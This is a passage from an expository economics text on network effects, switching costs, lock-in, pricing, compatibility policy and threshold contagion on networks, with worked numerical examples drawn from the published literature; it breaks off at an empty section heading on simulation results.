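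Announcing a product early can also leave users worse off. Suppose each million users adds 1 to the value of either option, A has no stand-alone benefit and B has one of 4.5. If nobody waits for B, A will have 15 million users when B launches. Without an announcement, B is worth at most 14.5 to the first newcomer and A at least 15, so B fails. If B is announced two years ahead, the 2 million users who arrive in that time can wait for it. B is then worth 16.5, while A stays at 13 million users and is worth 13. Even for the user who waits longest, the delay only reduces B's value to 13.5. Yet every user is worse off in this equilibrium than if nobody had waited. Someone arriving at launch, for example, would have got 25 from A, because A would have kept growing.

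In both examples, newcomers could also ignore the announcement and choose A, which remains an equilibrium. Lai adds that when users arrive one at a time, rather than in a continuous flow, an announcement can turn certain failure into certain success.

Announcements in Farrell and Saloner's model are true and customers believe them. Levy (1996) studied intentionally false ones in *Vaporware*. In Levy's model, two firms sell equally good products, and one will release an upgrade at a date that customers don't know. Customers who expect the upgrade to come soon buy that firm's current product so that they will be in its network when the upgrade arrives. A firm with a late upgrade can therefore profit from announcing an early date, but only if customers believe the announcement, and they trust the firm less once that date passes without an upgrade.

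In a 1995 case against Microsoft, the US Department of Justice argued that an announcement breaks antitrust law only if it is knowingly false and contributes to market power. Under that test, the harmful announcement in the example would be legal because it was true.

### Cutting prices for a while

In Farrell and Saloner's model, a firm that owns A can keep B out permanently with a temporary price cut. The cut keeps newcomers choosing A, and each of them adds to the installed base that B has to overcome.

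Suppose A has 5 million users, each million users add 1 to the value of either option, and B's stand-alone advantage is 16. Measured relative to A's stand-alone benefit, B is worth 16 even to a lone user, while A is worth at most 15, so B is certain to win without a price cut. The discount A's owner must offer depends on what newcomers expect each other to do. If they expect each other to choose A once it is cheaper, a discount slightly above 1 a year is enough. The owner can end it within a year, because A then has 6 million users and is worth as much as B is to a lone user. If newcomers expect each other to choose B, however, B is worth 26 to them and A only 5. The discount then has to start at 21, and A's owner can't end it until the installed base reaches 26 million, which takes 21 years.

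Such a cut would prevent a move that would benefit users as a whole, because B's advantage is more than twice A's installed base. If A had 20 million users and B's advantage were 35, the same cut would prevent a harmful move. Farrell and Saloner therefore call the effect on welfare ambiguous.

Lai points out that two usual legal tests for predatory pricing could miss this tactic. One is whether the price is below average variable cost, but a firm with a large enough installed base may not need to go that low. The other is whether costs would keep a defeated rival from coming back. But even if returning is free, A's owner can raise its price again without drawing the rival back, because A's installed base has grown.

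### Opposite tastes and the order of arrival

The newcomers so far have all had the same tastes. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) gave them different tastes and found that their order of arrival can decide which option wins. The model first appeared in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). In it, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one, so neither starts as the incumbent.

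Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose once and keep what they chose. Half prefer A and half prefer B. An option is worth more to a user when more people have already adopted it, but users ignore those who may adopt it later. Suppose that, before counting adopters, a user's preferred option is worth 10 more than the other, and that each earlier adopter of an option adds 2 to its value.

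A user who prefers B gets 10 + 2n_B from B and 2n_A from A, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. They choose A if it leads by more than 5 adopters. Until one option leads by 6, all users choose the one they prefer, assuming they also do so when the lead is 5 and the payoffs are tied. Once either option leads by 6, every later user chooses it, and its lead grows with each arrival.

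Until one option leads by 6, each arrival moves the lead one step in either direction with equal probability. If the options start even, this random walk takes an average of 36 arrivals to stop, which is the product of the distances to the two stopping points (6 × 6).

Fair tosses leave the average lead unchanged, so we can use it to calculate B's chance of winning. Suppose A leads by 3 and B wins with probability p. A's final lead is then 6 with probability 1 − p and −6 with probability p. The average must still be 3, so 6(1 − p) − 6p = 3, which gives p = 1/4.

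| A's current lead | Chance that B wins | Average number of further arrivals before one option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36 |
| 1 | 42% | 35 |
| 3 | 25% | 27 |
| 5 | 8% | 11 |

An option that most people prefer can lose. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for each option's chance of winning when unequal numbers of users prefer A and B. (Its simpler formula for equal numbers swaps the two options.) If 55% of arrivals prefer B, B wins 77% of the time from an even start. If A already leads by 3 users, B's chance falls to about 50%.

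Users can get locked in to a worse option without any chance events. Suppose all users are alike, and A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 3 for each earlier adopter. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later user picks A too. With the same number of earlier adopters, B would be worth more than A once that number passed five, but no one adopts B first.

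Small subsidies work only while the race is close. When A leads by 6, paying the next user who prefers B slightly more than 2 is enough to make them choose B and reopen the race. When A leads by 20, the payment has to be above 30, and it rises by 2 with each additional user who chooses A. Arthur therefore argues that timing is critical for a government that wants to influence the outcome. The government may also not know which technology would be better once developed.

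### When earlier adopters add nothing, or get in the way

All this depends on increasing returns, meaning that each adopter makes an option more attractive to the next. With constant returns, everyone follows their own taste, whatever earlier adopters chose. The lead can still grow large, but it becomes small relative to the number of users, so both market shares approach 50%.

With diminishing returns, earlier adopters make an option less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first. If each earlier adopter subtracts 2 from an option's payoff in the numerical example, then once A leads by 6, even people who prefer A choose B. A's lead then shrinks, and the market again approaches an even split whatever the order of arrival. In this case, even a small subsidy can change how many people choose each option at some future point.

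Increasing returns can also reach a limit. If earlier adopters could add at most 8 to an option's value, they would never outweigh a preference worth 10, and A and B would coexist. In the original example, one option excludes the other because the network benefit has no limit.

That assumption also makes an incumbent almost impossible to displace. If A leads by 100 users, B must be worth more than 200 extra to attract someone with no preference between the two. The required advantage grows with every user who chooses A.

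### What foresight changes

Farrell and Klemperer think Arthur's assumption that users care only about past adopters fits technologies that improve with experience better than it fits most network effects. Early users of an aircraft design make later aircraft safer, but someone joining a messaging network also benefits from people who join next year. Farrell and Klemperer describe Arthur's users as infinitely impatient. A more patient user might join the smaller network in the hope that others will follow, because its small size would then be only a temporary drawback.

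Foresight can also strengthen an early lead. In the numerical example, suppose each user also gets 2 from each of the next ten adopters who make the same choice. A user who prefers B but expects the next ten to choose A will choose A even if it trails by 4 users. If they expect the next ten to choose B, they will choose B even if A leads by 14. The number of existing users matters less than in Arthur's version, and beliefs about later adopters matter more. If people think the current leader will probably win, a lead of one user can be decisive. Arthur also found that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in more likely.

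Firms can also look ahead. Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody has a reason to pay the early users whose choices decide which one wins. A firm that owned B and expected large profits later might pay the 2 needed to reopen the competition.

### Chances to leave that come at random

Users who can't switch today may be able to when their equipment wears out or their contract ends. In the second half of their paper, Farrell and Saloner model two users of A who get chances to switch to B at random times. If one switches, the two are incompatible until the other gets a chance to follow. According to Farrell and Klemperer, Farrell and Saloner later compared these users to penguins, which want to dive for fish but worry that the first one in is most exposed to predators.

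Suppose each user gets a chance to switch once a year on average and the discount rate is 10%. Each user's yearly payoff is 0 when both use A and 1 when both use B. Under Lai's conditions, the outcome depends on what happens to a user who is temporarily alone.

| Payoff alone on B | Payoff alone on A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | −2 | Both end up on B, but each may wait for the other to go first |
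| −12 | −2 | Neither moves, though the pair would gain |
| −9 | −12 | The first to get a chance moves, though the pair loses |

In the first row, each user would rather follow, but would lead if the other never would. In the second, leading costs the leader too much. In the third, the leader ignores the large loss to the user left behind and wants to avoid being that user.

### Why a worse standard might survive efficiently

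In *QWERTY is efficient*, Guimaraes and Pereira (2016) extend the idea of random chances to a large population and reach a very different view of persistence from Arthur's. They conclude that if the intrinsically worse of two networks prevails, that outcome is efficient, and that users may move to the better one too early. The title refers to the standard keyboard layout. Researchers dispute whether its rival, the Dvorak layout, is better.

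*Dynamic coordination with timing frictions* (Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira, 2020) sets out the model in detail. Each user gets chances to choose between A and B at random times and has to keep the chosen option until the next chance. The same mathematics describes a population in which users leave at random and newcomers replace them. The payoff from each option is its quality, which changes randomly over time, plus a network benefit proportional to its share of users. The network effect is equally strong for both options. Users look ahead, and the only switching cost is the wait for a chance to switch.

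These random changes in quality determine what users expect each other to choose. If B were far enough ahead, users would choose it whatever others did. A user deciding when B's lead is just short of that point knows that the lead may soon pass it, and that others would then choose B. This makes B worth choosing at a slightly smaller lead, which gives others a reason to choose it at a smaller lead still. The same reasoning applies to A, starting from the point where A is so much better that everyone would choose it. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, so there is only one equilibrium.

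When the random changes are very small, users with a chance to choose pick B if its lead in quality is more than

v·r(1 − 2x_B)/(r + 2m),

where v is the strength of the network effect, r the discount rate, m the average number of chances per year and x_B the share of B. Put the base model's payoffs into this framework and, when nobody yet uses B, users leave A if q is below m/(r + 2m). That is the limit found earlier for a joint move in Biglaiser and colleagues' model when switching is free. But in that model everyone staying on A was an equilibrium as well, and random changes in quality rule it out.

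Suppose v is 1, r is 5% and chances come once every five years on average. If everyone starts on A, users begin to move to B when its quality lead passes 0.11. For users as a whole, the move is worthwhile only if the lead is above 0.22. The second threshold is always twice the first, the same factor as for newcomers who act as a group in Farrell and Saloner's model with equal network effects.

The difference comes from the transition. Suppose the quality of A is 0 and the quality of B is 0.15, so everyone gets 1 while all use A. After about three and a half years, half the users have moved to B. They get 0.65, and those still on A get 0.5. Everyone eventually gets 1.15, but this gain is too small and comes too late to make up for the losses during the years when users are split. The first users to switch do so anyway because some of the loss falls on those still using A.

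So if people are still using a worse standard, B's lead must be below 0.11. Switching would then do more harm than good, and subsidizing it would be a mistake. This conclusion depends on every user acting on the single threshold. In Farrell and Saloner's model, where quality is fixed, newcomers can fail to adopt a good challenger simply because they expect each other to stay with A.

The conclusion also requires A and B to have equally strong network effects. The general formulas of Guimaraes and colleagues allow for unequal ones. Suppose B's network effect is 2 and A's is 1, with the other numbers unchanged. Users as a whole would gain from moving to B if its stand-alone quality were less than 0.67 below A's, but they move only if it is less than 0.33 below. If it is 0.5 below, they stay on A when they should leave, as in the earlier example of a challenger that is weak at first but gains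 more from each user.

Guimaraes and Pereira (2014), in *Coordination with timing frictions and payoff heterogeneity*, study users with different tastes and find that they follow the crowd less than would be best for everyone. This result again favours staying together over moving early to a better option. But in a later model by Guimaraes and Jardanovski, in *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*, users also differ in how much they affect others. The economy can then get stuck in an inefficient state, and subsidies that pay users for the benefits they bring to others can improve welfare.

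## Firms that choose prices and compatibility

When A and B have owners, users compare prices as well as benefits. In Farrell and Saloner's model, A's owner could use a temporary discount to keep a challenger out. B's owner can cut prices too, but how much it needs to cut them depends on what users expect each other to do.

### What expectations are worth

In the earlier example, everyone uses A, q is 0.25 and leaving A costs 0.2. Now the owners of A and B each charge a price per period. Before prices are counted, an A-user who expects a share x of the others to be on B gains x − 0.45 by moving, so the user moves if B's price minus A's price is below x − 0.45.

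| What each user expects of the others | Users move to B if its price is |
|---|---|
| They stay with A whatever the prices | more than 0.45 below A's |
| They choose the option that is the better deal if everyone uses it | less than 0.30 above A's |
| They move to B whatever the prices | less than 0.55 above A's |

The 0.30 is each user's gain when everyone moves together. B's owner can charge more than that if users are sure that the others are leaving, because anyone who stays on A will be alone and get nothing. For example, if A is free and B costs 0.40, everyone moves and ends up with 0.15, less than the 0.25 they had before. The difference between the best and worst expectations is worth 1 to B's owner, twice the 0.5 by which B's intrinsic benefit exceeds A's.

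A firm that users expect to win can therefore keep the market with a worse product. Suppose both products cost nothing to supply and users can choose to buy neither. If everyone expects the others to stay with A, its owner can charge 0.25, A's full value to each user. If B were free, users would each gain 0.55 by switching together, but a user who switched alone would lose the switching cost of 0.2. If B's owner instead paid users 0.3 to join, a user who switched alone would gain 0.1, and A's owner could keep everyone by cutting its price to just below 0.15. A's owner only has to match the gain from switching alone, which is much smaller than the 0.85 each user would gain if all of them switched.

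Farrell and Klemperer give a reason users might ignore a rival's low price. A firm with a better product can afford to win back the market after losing a few sales. Each user then knows that neither their own choice nor this month's prices will change which product wins. Users may also favour a firm for its past success, its wealth or its control of an important complement. The favoured firm can then charge for the network effect as well as for any advantage in quality.

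Such expectations also affect which improvements are worth making. Doubling B's intrinsic benefit wouldn't attract a user who expects to be alone on B, because B is worth nothing to a lone user. B's owner would have to raise that value above 0.45. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that rivals of a favoured firm have little reason to make ordinary improvements and a strong reason to attempt dramatic ones.

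### Prices that depend on how many people join

Paying every user 0.45 per period would overcome bad expectations but would be expensive. In theory, B's owner can overcome them without paying anyone by making the price depend on B's share. Suppose A is free and B's owner promises to charge slightly less than 0.75x − 0.45 if a share x of users join. A lone user would receive 0.45, users would pay about nothing if 60% joined, and they would pay almost 0.30 if everyone did. Whatever the others do, someone who moves gets slightly more than 0.25 after the switching cost, and users can never get more than 0.25 from A. So everyone moves, and B's owner never has to make the promised payments.

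These contracts are rare. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that users may doubt that a new firm could afford the refunds, or may suspect a catch in the small print. People might also take the money and keep using A, which is a problem because a network benefits from use, not ownership. Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge that there may instead be no coordination problem for the contracts to solve, but think it more likely that the contracts are hard to make work.

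The contracts can also bring about a move that leaves users and B's owner worse off in total. Suppose leaving A costs 0.6, so that a joint move would lower each user's benefit from 0.25 to 0.15. B's owner signs up users one by one and guarantees each of them slightly more than A will be worth once earlier signers have left. The guarantee falls from about 0.25 for the first user to almost nothing for the last, and averages about 0.125. Since B is worth 0.15 to each user after the switching cost, its owner keeps about 0.025 per user. This works only if A's owner can't make similar offers.

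### Low prices first, high prices later

Real firms more often charge little at first and more later. Suppose a product costs 5 to supply in each of two periods, and switching to an identical rival product in the second period costs a buyer 2. Whichever firm makes the first sale can charge 7 for the second, because the rival can't profitably sell below 5. Competition for the first sale drives the first price down to 3. The buyer pays 10 in total, which is what the two units cost to supply. Economists call this "competition for the market", because firms compete for a buyer's whole series of purchases, or for a population of users, before anyone is tied to one firm.

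With switching costs alone, a firm offers a customer a low price at first and charges that same customer a high price later. If there are also network effects, the firm can offer early users a low price because later users will follow them, and recover the discount by charging the later users more.

Farrell and Klemperer doubt that early competition usually returns all of the later profit to customers. Even when it does, the changing prices lead people to buy too much at one time and too little at another, and mislead them about when to switch. A firm with many customers also has less reason to cut its price if it must charge old and new customers the same. Switching costs can therefore help a small entrant that wants only new customers, but they can hinder one that needs to win over existing users.

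### Technologies with and without owners

A supplier has no reason to offer an introductory price below cost on a technology that nobody owns, because other suppliers would take the later profits. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) studies how this affects the choice between two technologies. In a simplified version, two equally large groups of users arrive one after the other. Technology A costs 4 per user to supply in both periods, while technology B costs 8 in the first period and 1 in the second. The second group values compatibility with the first at 5.

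| Who has an owner | Winner | First group pays | Second group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | A | just under 8 | 6 |
| Only B | B | just under 4 | 9 |
| Both | B | just under 2 | 9 |

In the last row, if B's owner wins the first group, it can charge the second group 9, which is A's cost of 4 plus the 5 that compatibility is worth. It would then make a profit of 8 on each later user, so it is willing to lose up to 8 on each early user and could lower its first price to 0. If A's owner won the first group, it could charge the second only 6, for a profit of 2, so it would not set its first price below 2.

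Supplying one user from each group costs 8 with A and 9 with B, so it is wasteful when B wins in the table. If B cost 6 at first instead of 8, it would be cheaper overall, but the winner in each row would be the same. Katz and Shapiro found this pattern more generally. If neither technology has an owner, the one that is better early has the advantage. If only one has an owner, that one has the advantage and can win even if it is inferior. If both have owners, the one that will be better later has the advantage, because a low future cost raises its owner's future profit and lowers what the rival could earn.

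Farrell and Klemperer still expect early users to have too much influence more often than too little. A firm with a promising future can't always turn it into low prices today, especially if the price would have to be negative.

### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

This example includes a network effect but no switching cost, because the second group has no product to give up. *Bertrand Competition in Markets with Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Suleymanova and Wey, 2008) studies price competition with both. Two firms sell equally good products, and everyone already uses one of the two. Among each product's users, the cost of switching rises steadily from zero for the least attached to a maximum for the most attached. Users first form expectations about the firms' market shares, and then the firms set prices. In equilibrium, the expectations prove correct.

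The result depends on the starting shares and on a ratio, k. Its numerator is the switching cost of the most attached user when one firm has the whole market. Its denominator is what a user gains from everyone being on the same product. If a firm starts with a share s and both firms keep some users, its new share is

(k(1 + s) − 1) / (3k − 2).

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the following paths.

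| k | Leader's starting share | Its share in later periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 65%, 57.5%, 53.8%, and eventually 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 70%, 90%, 100% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 35% next period, or 0%, or 100%, depending on expectations |

When k is above 1, the firms end up sharing the market equally. When k is between one half and 1, one firm takes the whole market. When k is one half or below, the model does not yield a single prediction.

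High switching costs thus erode a lead. In the base model, where nobody set prices, they froze the shares. Here, a firm with many attached users earns more by charging them a high price than by keeping all of them. With a network effect of 1 and k equal to 2, the leader charges 1.3 and its rival 0.7. The leader's larger network is worth only 0.3 more to a user, less than the price difference of 0.6, so its least attached users leave. When k is 0.8 and the leader starts with 60%, the prices are 0.56 and 0.24. The leader's network is now worth 0.4 more, which exceeds the price difference of 0.32, so its lead grows.

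The fall from 80% to 35% when k is 0.4 is harder to believe. It happens only if users expect the smaller firm to overtake the leader and leave it with exactly 35%. If they expected the leader's share to be one percentage point higher, it would turn out about 1.7 points higher, which would justify raising their expectations again. One firm taking the whole market seems much more likely.

Suleymanova and Wey point out that switching costs often start low and grow as people learn a product and buy things that work with it. A market could then move into the range where one firm takes over. But the products in their model are equally good, so it can show only whether a lead lasts, not whether a better challenger displaces an incumbent. Firms and users in the model also consider only the current period.

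### Firms that look ahead

Chen (2011), in *How do Switching Costs Affect Market Concentration and Prices in Network Industries?*, modelled firms that plan for the future. Two firms share a population of up to 20 users. In each period one person chooses a product, and some existing products wear out. That buyer may face a cost to switch brands and chooses whichever product is best at that moment. Chen solved the model numerically for many combinations of network effects and switching costs, both measured in the same units as prices.

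Switching costs have two opposing effects on a larger firm's price. Higher switching costs today make its existing users easier to exploit, so the firm raises its price and loses sales. Higher switching costs in the future make a large installed base last longer, so the firm cuts its price to build one. When buyers must choose one of the two products, the incentive to cut the price is stronger than the incentive to raise it at low switching costs, and weaker at high ones.

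Chen measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' shares, which gives 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. With a network effect of 3 and a 6% chance of each product wearing out in a period, the results were as follows.

| Switching cost | Concentration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.645 |
| 1.0 | 0.664 |
| 1.6 | 0.647 |
| 1.8 | 0.544 |
| 3.0 | 0.520 |

The sharp drop between 1.6 and 1.8 occurs because the firms stop fighting for dominance. With a network effect of 2.2, the same change happens between switching costs of 1 and 2. At a switching cost of 1, both firms charge negative prices at the start, and in the long run the larger one has about 2.7 times as many users as the smaller one and makes 71% of sales. At a switching cost of 2, opening prices are about 1, the larger firm ends up with only 1.4 times as many users, and both firms earn more. Each firm has a group of users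 it can overcharge, and neither wants to change that, so the market is less concentrated without being more competitive.

The results change if buyers can choose to buy neither product. Firms then can't raise prices as much on the users they have locked in, and higher switching costs always increase concentration. Higher switching costs also lower average prices when network effects are modest, because firms have to make up for a less attractive product, but raise them when network effects are strong. If buyers must buy one of the products, higher switching costs generally raise average prices however strong the network effects are.

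Chen compares these predictions with two empirical studies. Park found that mobile phone prices in the United States fell after customers became able to keep their numbers when changing networks. Dubé and colleagues estimated that switching costs lower the prices of orange juice and margarine, which have no obvious network effects and which shoppers can easily choose not to buy. Both findings fit the model, but the comparison is a weak test because the two markets differ in so many ways.

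### When firms make their products compatible

Firms can also remove the users' coordination problem by making their products work together. Compatibility makes both products more attractive, but the larger firm gives up the advantage of its larger network. In Suleymanova and Wey's model, everyone buys one of the two products, so compatibility can't bring in new customers. Unless the firms start out equal, one of them always loses from compatibility, and they never agree to it without a side payment.

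In *Avoiding Market Dominance* (Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington, 2008), two firms decide each period whether to make their products compatible, which requires both to agree, and then set prices. One new buyer arrives per period, has no switching cost, and can choose neither product, so compatibility can enlarge the market. The smaller firm almost always wants compatibility. The larger one agrees if their installed bases are similar, because it then gains more from the larger market than it loses to its rival.

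When chance gives one firm a clear lead, the smaller firm can keep such an agreement from collapsing by cutting its price. In one example, the smaller firm has 4 users. It charges 1.3 when the larger firm has 9 users and 1.0 when the larger firm has 10, the most it can have and still accept compatibility. At 11 users the larger firm refuses, and the smaller one drops its price to −0.1 to narrow the gap and restore the agreement. The larger firm cuts its own price only from 1.8 to 1.7 as it goes from 9 users to 10.

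The option of making products compatible can keep a market from tipping. With a fairly strong network effect and a customer turnover rate of 7%, the most common long-run outcome is 15 users for one firm and 1 for the other if the firms don't have this option, and 8 each if they do. But when network effects are very strong and turnover is low, dominating the market is so profitable that the firms stay incompatible and one of them takes over.

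Chen and colleagues also compared three policies for a new market in which neither firm has any users. Firms did best when the government required compatibility, because neither had a reason to fight for dominance. When network effects were modest, users did best if firms could choose whether to be compatible, because the smaller firm offered deep discounts. When network effects were strong, users did at least as well under a ban on compatibility, which forced the firms to compete hard on price.

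### Should governments favour compatibility?

Farrell and Klemperer favour what they call "thoughtfully pro-compatibility public policy". They accept that competition for the market can work well in principle, but argue that incompatibility more often weakens competition. Users bear switching costs or stay with a product that suits them badly. New firms have to overcome both an installed base and the expectation that they will fail. Incompatibility is often profitable for a dominant firm even when it is inefficient, so firms probably choose it too often.

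Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that markets already solve the coordination problem. Small groups can agree to switch together by talking. The people who gain most from using the same product are usually friends or colleagues, and it is in their interest to keep such an agreement. Large groups can't negotiate, but firms can coordinate them through prices, advertising and sales campaigns. The owner of a better technology profits from coordinating its adoption. If the technology has no owner, firms that sell related services may promote it, as some do with open-source software.

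In the example with q = 0.25 and a switching cost of 0.2, B's owner could collect up to 0.30 per user if users moved to B together, and that money could pay for coordination. But Spulber doesn't show that advertising would change what users expect of each other, and the contracts that would make those expectations irrelevant are rare.

Spulber also regards switching costs as ordinary costs of buying something new. A typist is sensible to count the effort of learning another keyboard and to ignore the effort already spent on the old one. This is right, but it doesn't solve the problem of users who would gain by moving together, even after switching costs, but who still refuse to go first.

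Spulber's most original argument is that firms may choose too much compatibility. Suppose 100 users are divided equally between two firms and the value of a network is the square root of its number of users. Compatibility raises this value from 7.1 to 10, but in Spulber's model it also raises the price by 7.1, so each user loses 4.1. The price rises because compatibility removes a strong reason for both firms to cut prices. When the products are incompatible, the users a firm attracts with a price cut make its product more attractive to others.

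Suleymanova and Wey reach the opposite conclusion, that compatibility always benefits users, because they make a different assumption about expectations. In their model, users form expectations about market shares before they see any prices, so a price cut can't start a bandwagon. When the firms are evenly matched, compatibility therefore leaves prices unchanged and users keep the whole gain. In Spulber's model, users revise their expectations as soon as a price changes. If people are slow to believe that a cheaper product will catch on, the case for compatibility is stronger than Spulber suggests.

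As evidence, Spulber says that products in communications and computing mostly work together and that new ones keep replacing old ones. He notes that the European Commission predicted Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its rivals, shortly before Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes became popular. That is a good example of a regulator misjudging where a market would tip. His example of the telephone network is less convincing, because US law has required telephone companies to connect with each other since 1996. We also can't tell from rapid innovation how many better products failed for lack of users.

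Spulber's pricing model also has two evenly matched firms, while Farrell and Klemperer worry most about dominant firms. Chen and colleagues find that when one firm is far ahead, it refuses compatibility, while its rival wants it. A rule requiring compatibility has the most effect in such a market, because two evenly matched firms might have agreed to make their products compatible without the rule.

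## Neighbourhoods and the spread of an option through a network

Users in the last section cared how many people in the whole market had each product. In the base model, only a user's own contacts count, who make up the user's neighbourhood.

An A-user with z contacts switches to B if more than z(q + c_A) of them use B. With q = 0.25 and c_A = 0.2, the tipping share is 0.45, so someone with ten contacts switches once five of them use B, even if those five are the only B-users in a city of a million. Prices are fixed again in the models below, and users respond to their contacts' current choices without making mistakes, except in one set of simulations.

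### One contact or several

In simple contagion, a single contact can be enough to pass something on. Diseases spread this way, and so does news that an app exists. If each B-user among a person's contacts has an independent 10% chance of converting that person, five B-users together have a 41% chance, regardless of how many other contacts the person has.

In threshold contagion, a person switches from A to B only when a large enough share of their contacts have switched, so contacts who stay on A count against B. In the example, five B-users among ten contacts are enough, but five among twelve are not.

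The base model is a case of threshold contagion, although a single B-user can still convert someone with few contacts. One B-user is enough to convert a person with up to two contacts if the tipping share is 0.45, and up to six if it is 0.15.

### When a few users can convert everyone

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked when a finite group on B can convert an infinite population in which each person has a limited number of contacts. If everyone met everyone, the group would be a negligible share of the population and nobody would follow it, but in a network it can be a large share of somebody's contacts. Each network has a contagion threshold. Some finite group can convert everyone if the tipping share is below this threshold, but none can if it is above.

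Morris's model has no switching costs, so the tipping share, the fraction of a user's neighbours who must use B before the user leaves A, is q. A cost c_A of leaving A raises it to q + c_A. The cost of leaving B doesn't affect whether B spreads, because Morris shows that the contagion threshold is the same even if B-users never go back. The threshold is also the same whether users reconsider all at once or one at a time.

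In a line of people who each know only the person on either side, two neighbours start on B and everyone else starts on A. The next person on each side has one of two contacts on B, a share of 0.5, which is above the tipping share of 0.45. Both switch, then the next person on each side does, and B gains two users per period indefinitely.

On a square grid, each person has four contacts. If B-users fill a solid square, a person just outside it has one contact on B, a share of 0.25, and stays on A. The square doesn't grow even if it contains a million users. A group with a ragged outline can fill in its notches, where people have two contacts on B, but it never spreads beyond the smallest rectangle that contains it.

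| How people are connected | Contacts each | Contagion threshold | With q = 0.25, B can spread if c_A is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Square grid | 4 | 0.25 | 0, so never |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Square grid, everyone up to five steps away in each direction | 120 | 0.458 | 0.208 |

These differences depend on the share of a person's contacts who are already on B when B reaches them, not on the number of contacts. On a line, the threshold is still one half even if each person knows the nearest hundred people on either side. Adding diagonals to the grid helps B spread because someone beside a flat edge of the area using B then has three of their eight contacts inside it.

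No network has a contagion threshold above one half. Morris proves this by counting the links between B-users and A-users. When a person switches to B, their links to B-users leave the count and their links to A-users join it. If people switch only when more than half of their contacts are on B, each switch removes more links than it adds, so the count falls by at least one. It can't go below zero. Ten initial B-users with seven contacts each have at most 70 such links, so they can set off at most 70 further switches, however large the population.

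B can therefore spread from a small group only if q + c_A is at most one half, that is, if an A-user whose contacts are evenly split would not prefer to stay. This limit is nearly the same as in the model of Biglaiser and colleagues, where users looked ahead and had repeated chances to move. When q is 0.25 and leaving A costs 0.4, everyone would gain from a joint move, but a few users cannot start one in any network of contacts.

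The threshold can be close to one half only if B spreads slowly. In a hierarchy where each person has one superior and four subordinates, the threshold is only 0.2. B spreads down the hierarchy quickly, but each person it reaches has only one of their five contacts already using it. Morris finds that the threshold is close to one half if the network is sufficiently regular and the number of people within k steps of a person grows more slowly than exponentially with k.

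People in real acquaintance networks are linked by much shorter chains than they would be if they knew only their nearest neighbours. Morris cites Stanley Milgram's finding that two randomly chosen Americans were typically five steps apart, when the population was about 200 million and people had roughly 500 acquaintances each. If those people stood in a circle and each knew the nearest 250 on either side, the typical distance would be 200,000 steps.

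A few long-range links needn't stop B from spreading, though. Morris combines a line with a hierarchy, so most of a person's contacts are local and a few are distant. If each person knows the nearest 50 people on either side, plus one superior and four subordinates, the threshold is at least 50/105, or 0.476. B could then spread at a tipping share of 0.45, even though everyone is only a few steps from a great many others.

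### Groups that hold out

At a tipping share of 0.45, an A-user stays if at least 55% of their contacts use A. So if every member of a group has at least 55% of their contacts inside it, and all of them start on A, none will switch, whatever happens outside. Morris calls such groups cohesive. A working-paper version, Morris (1997), gives the example of families of four in which each person knows the other three and one outsider. The outsider is only a quarter of each person's contacts. If B recruits two members of a family, the other two follow, since each then has two of four contacts on B, but the spread stops there. On the square grid, any two adjacent rows of A-users form a similar barrier, because each person in them has three of four contacts within the two rows.

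Cohesive groups are also the only thing that can stop B from spreading. When the switching ends, everyone still on A has at least 55% of their contacts on A, so they form a cohesive group themselves.

A and B can therefore coexist in a network even when switching is free, whereas in a fully mixed population they could coexist only with switching costs. Morris proves that on networks where the number of people within k steps grows slowly, a stable mix exists whenever q is between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold. On the square grid, that range is 0.25 to 0.75.

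A stable mix of A and B can leave users worse off than if B had never appeared. Suppose q = 0.25, switching is free, each A-user has a quarter of their contacts on B, and each B-user has three quarters of theirs on A. Nobody gains by switching, and everyone gets 0.1875, compared with 0.25 if all used A and 0.75 if all used B. Chen and Wu (2014), in *Price of Anarchy of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, prove that with free switching, total payoffs in a stable mix can't fall below this level. They can fall lower when switching is costly. With both switching costs at 0.2, a mix is stable even if the A-users have only 55% of their contacts on A, for a payoff of 0.1375, and the B-users have only 5% on B, for a payoff of 0.0375.

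### Two prunings at once

B might also start with many users scattered through the network. Roca and colleagues asked how large B's starting share must then be for B to survive or take over. They adapted percolation theory, which physicists use to study problems such as how fire spreads through a forest.

The starting version of the model takes the group of all B-users and repeatedly removes anyone with fewer than k contacts still in the group. Each removal leaves that person's contacts with one fewer contact in the group, so some of them may then fall below k and be removed too. The process stops when everyone left has at least k contacts in the group. B percolates if those left include a connected cluster that makes up a sizeable fraction of the network.

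The base model determines k. A B-user leaves if x_B < q − c_B, which for someone with z contacts means having fewer than z(q − c_B) contacts on B. Contacts come in whole numbers, so the smallest number that keeps a B-user on B is

k_B = ⌈z(q − c_B)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. An A-user leaves if x_B > q + c_A, which is the same as x_A < 1 − q − c_A. The smallest number of A contacts that keeps an A-user on A is therefore

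k_A = ⌈z(1 − q − c_A)⌉.

Here, a person pruned from B becomes an A-user, whereas in ordinary percolation a removed person disappears. The switch gives each of their A-using contacts one more contact on A, which may keep some of them from leaving. The two prunings therefore interfere with each other, and Roca and colleagues found that calculating them separately gives poor predictions.

The interference helps the less common option. When B is rare, only a few A-users have enough B-users around them to leave A, and they switch almost immediately. Departures from B continue for longer, so the new B-users arrive in time to keep some existing B-users from leaving.

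### What the simulations found

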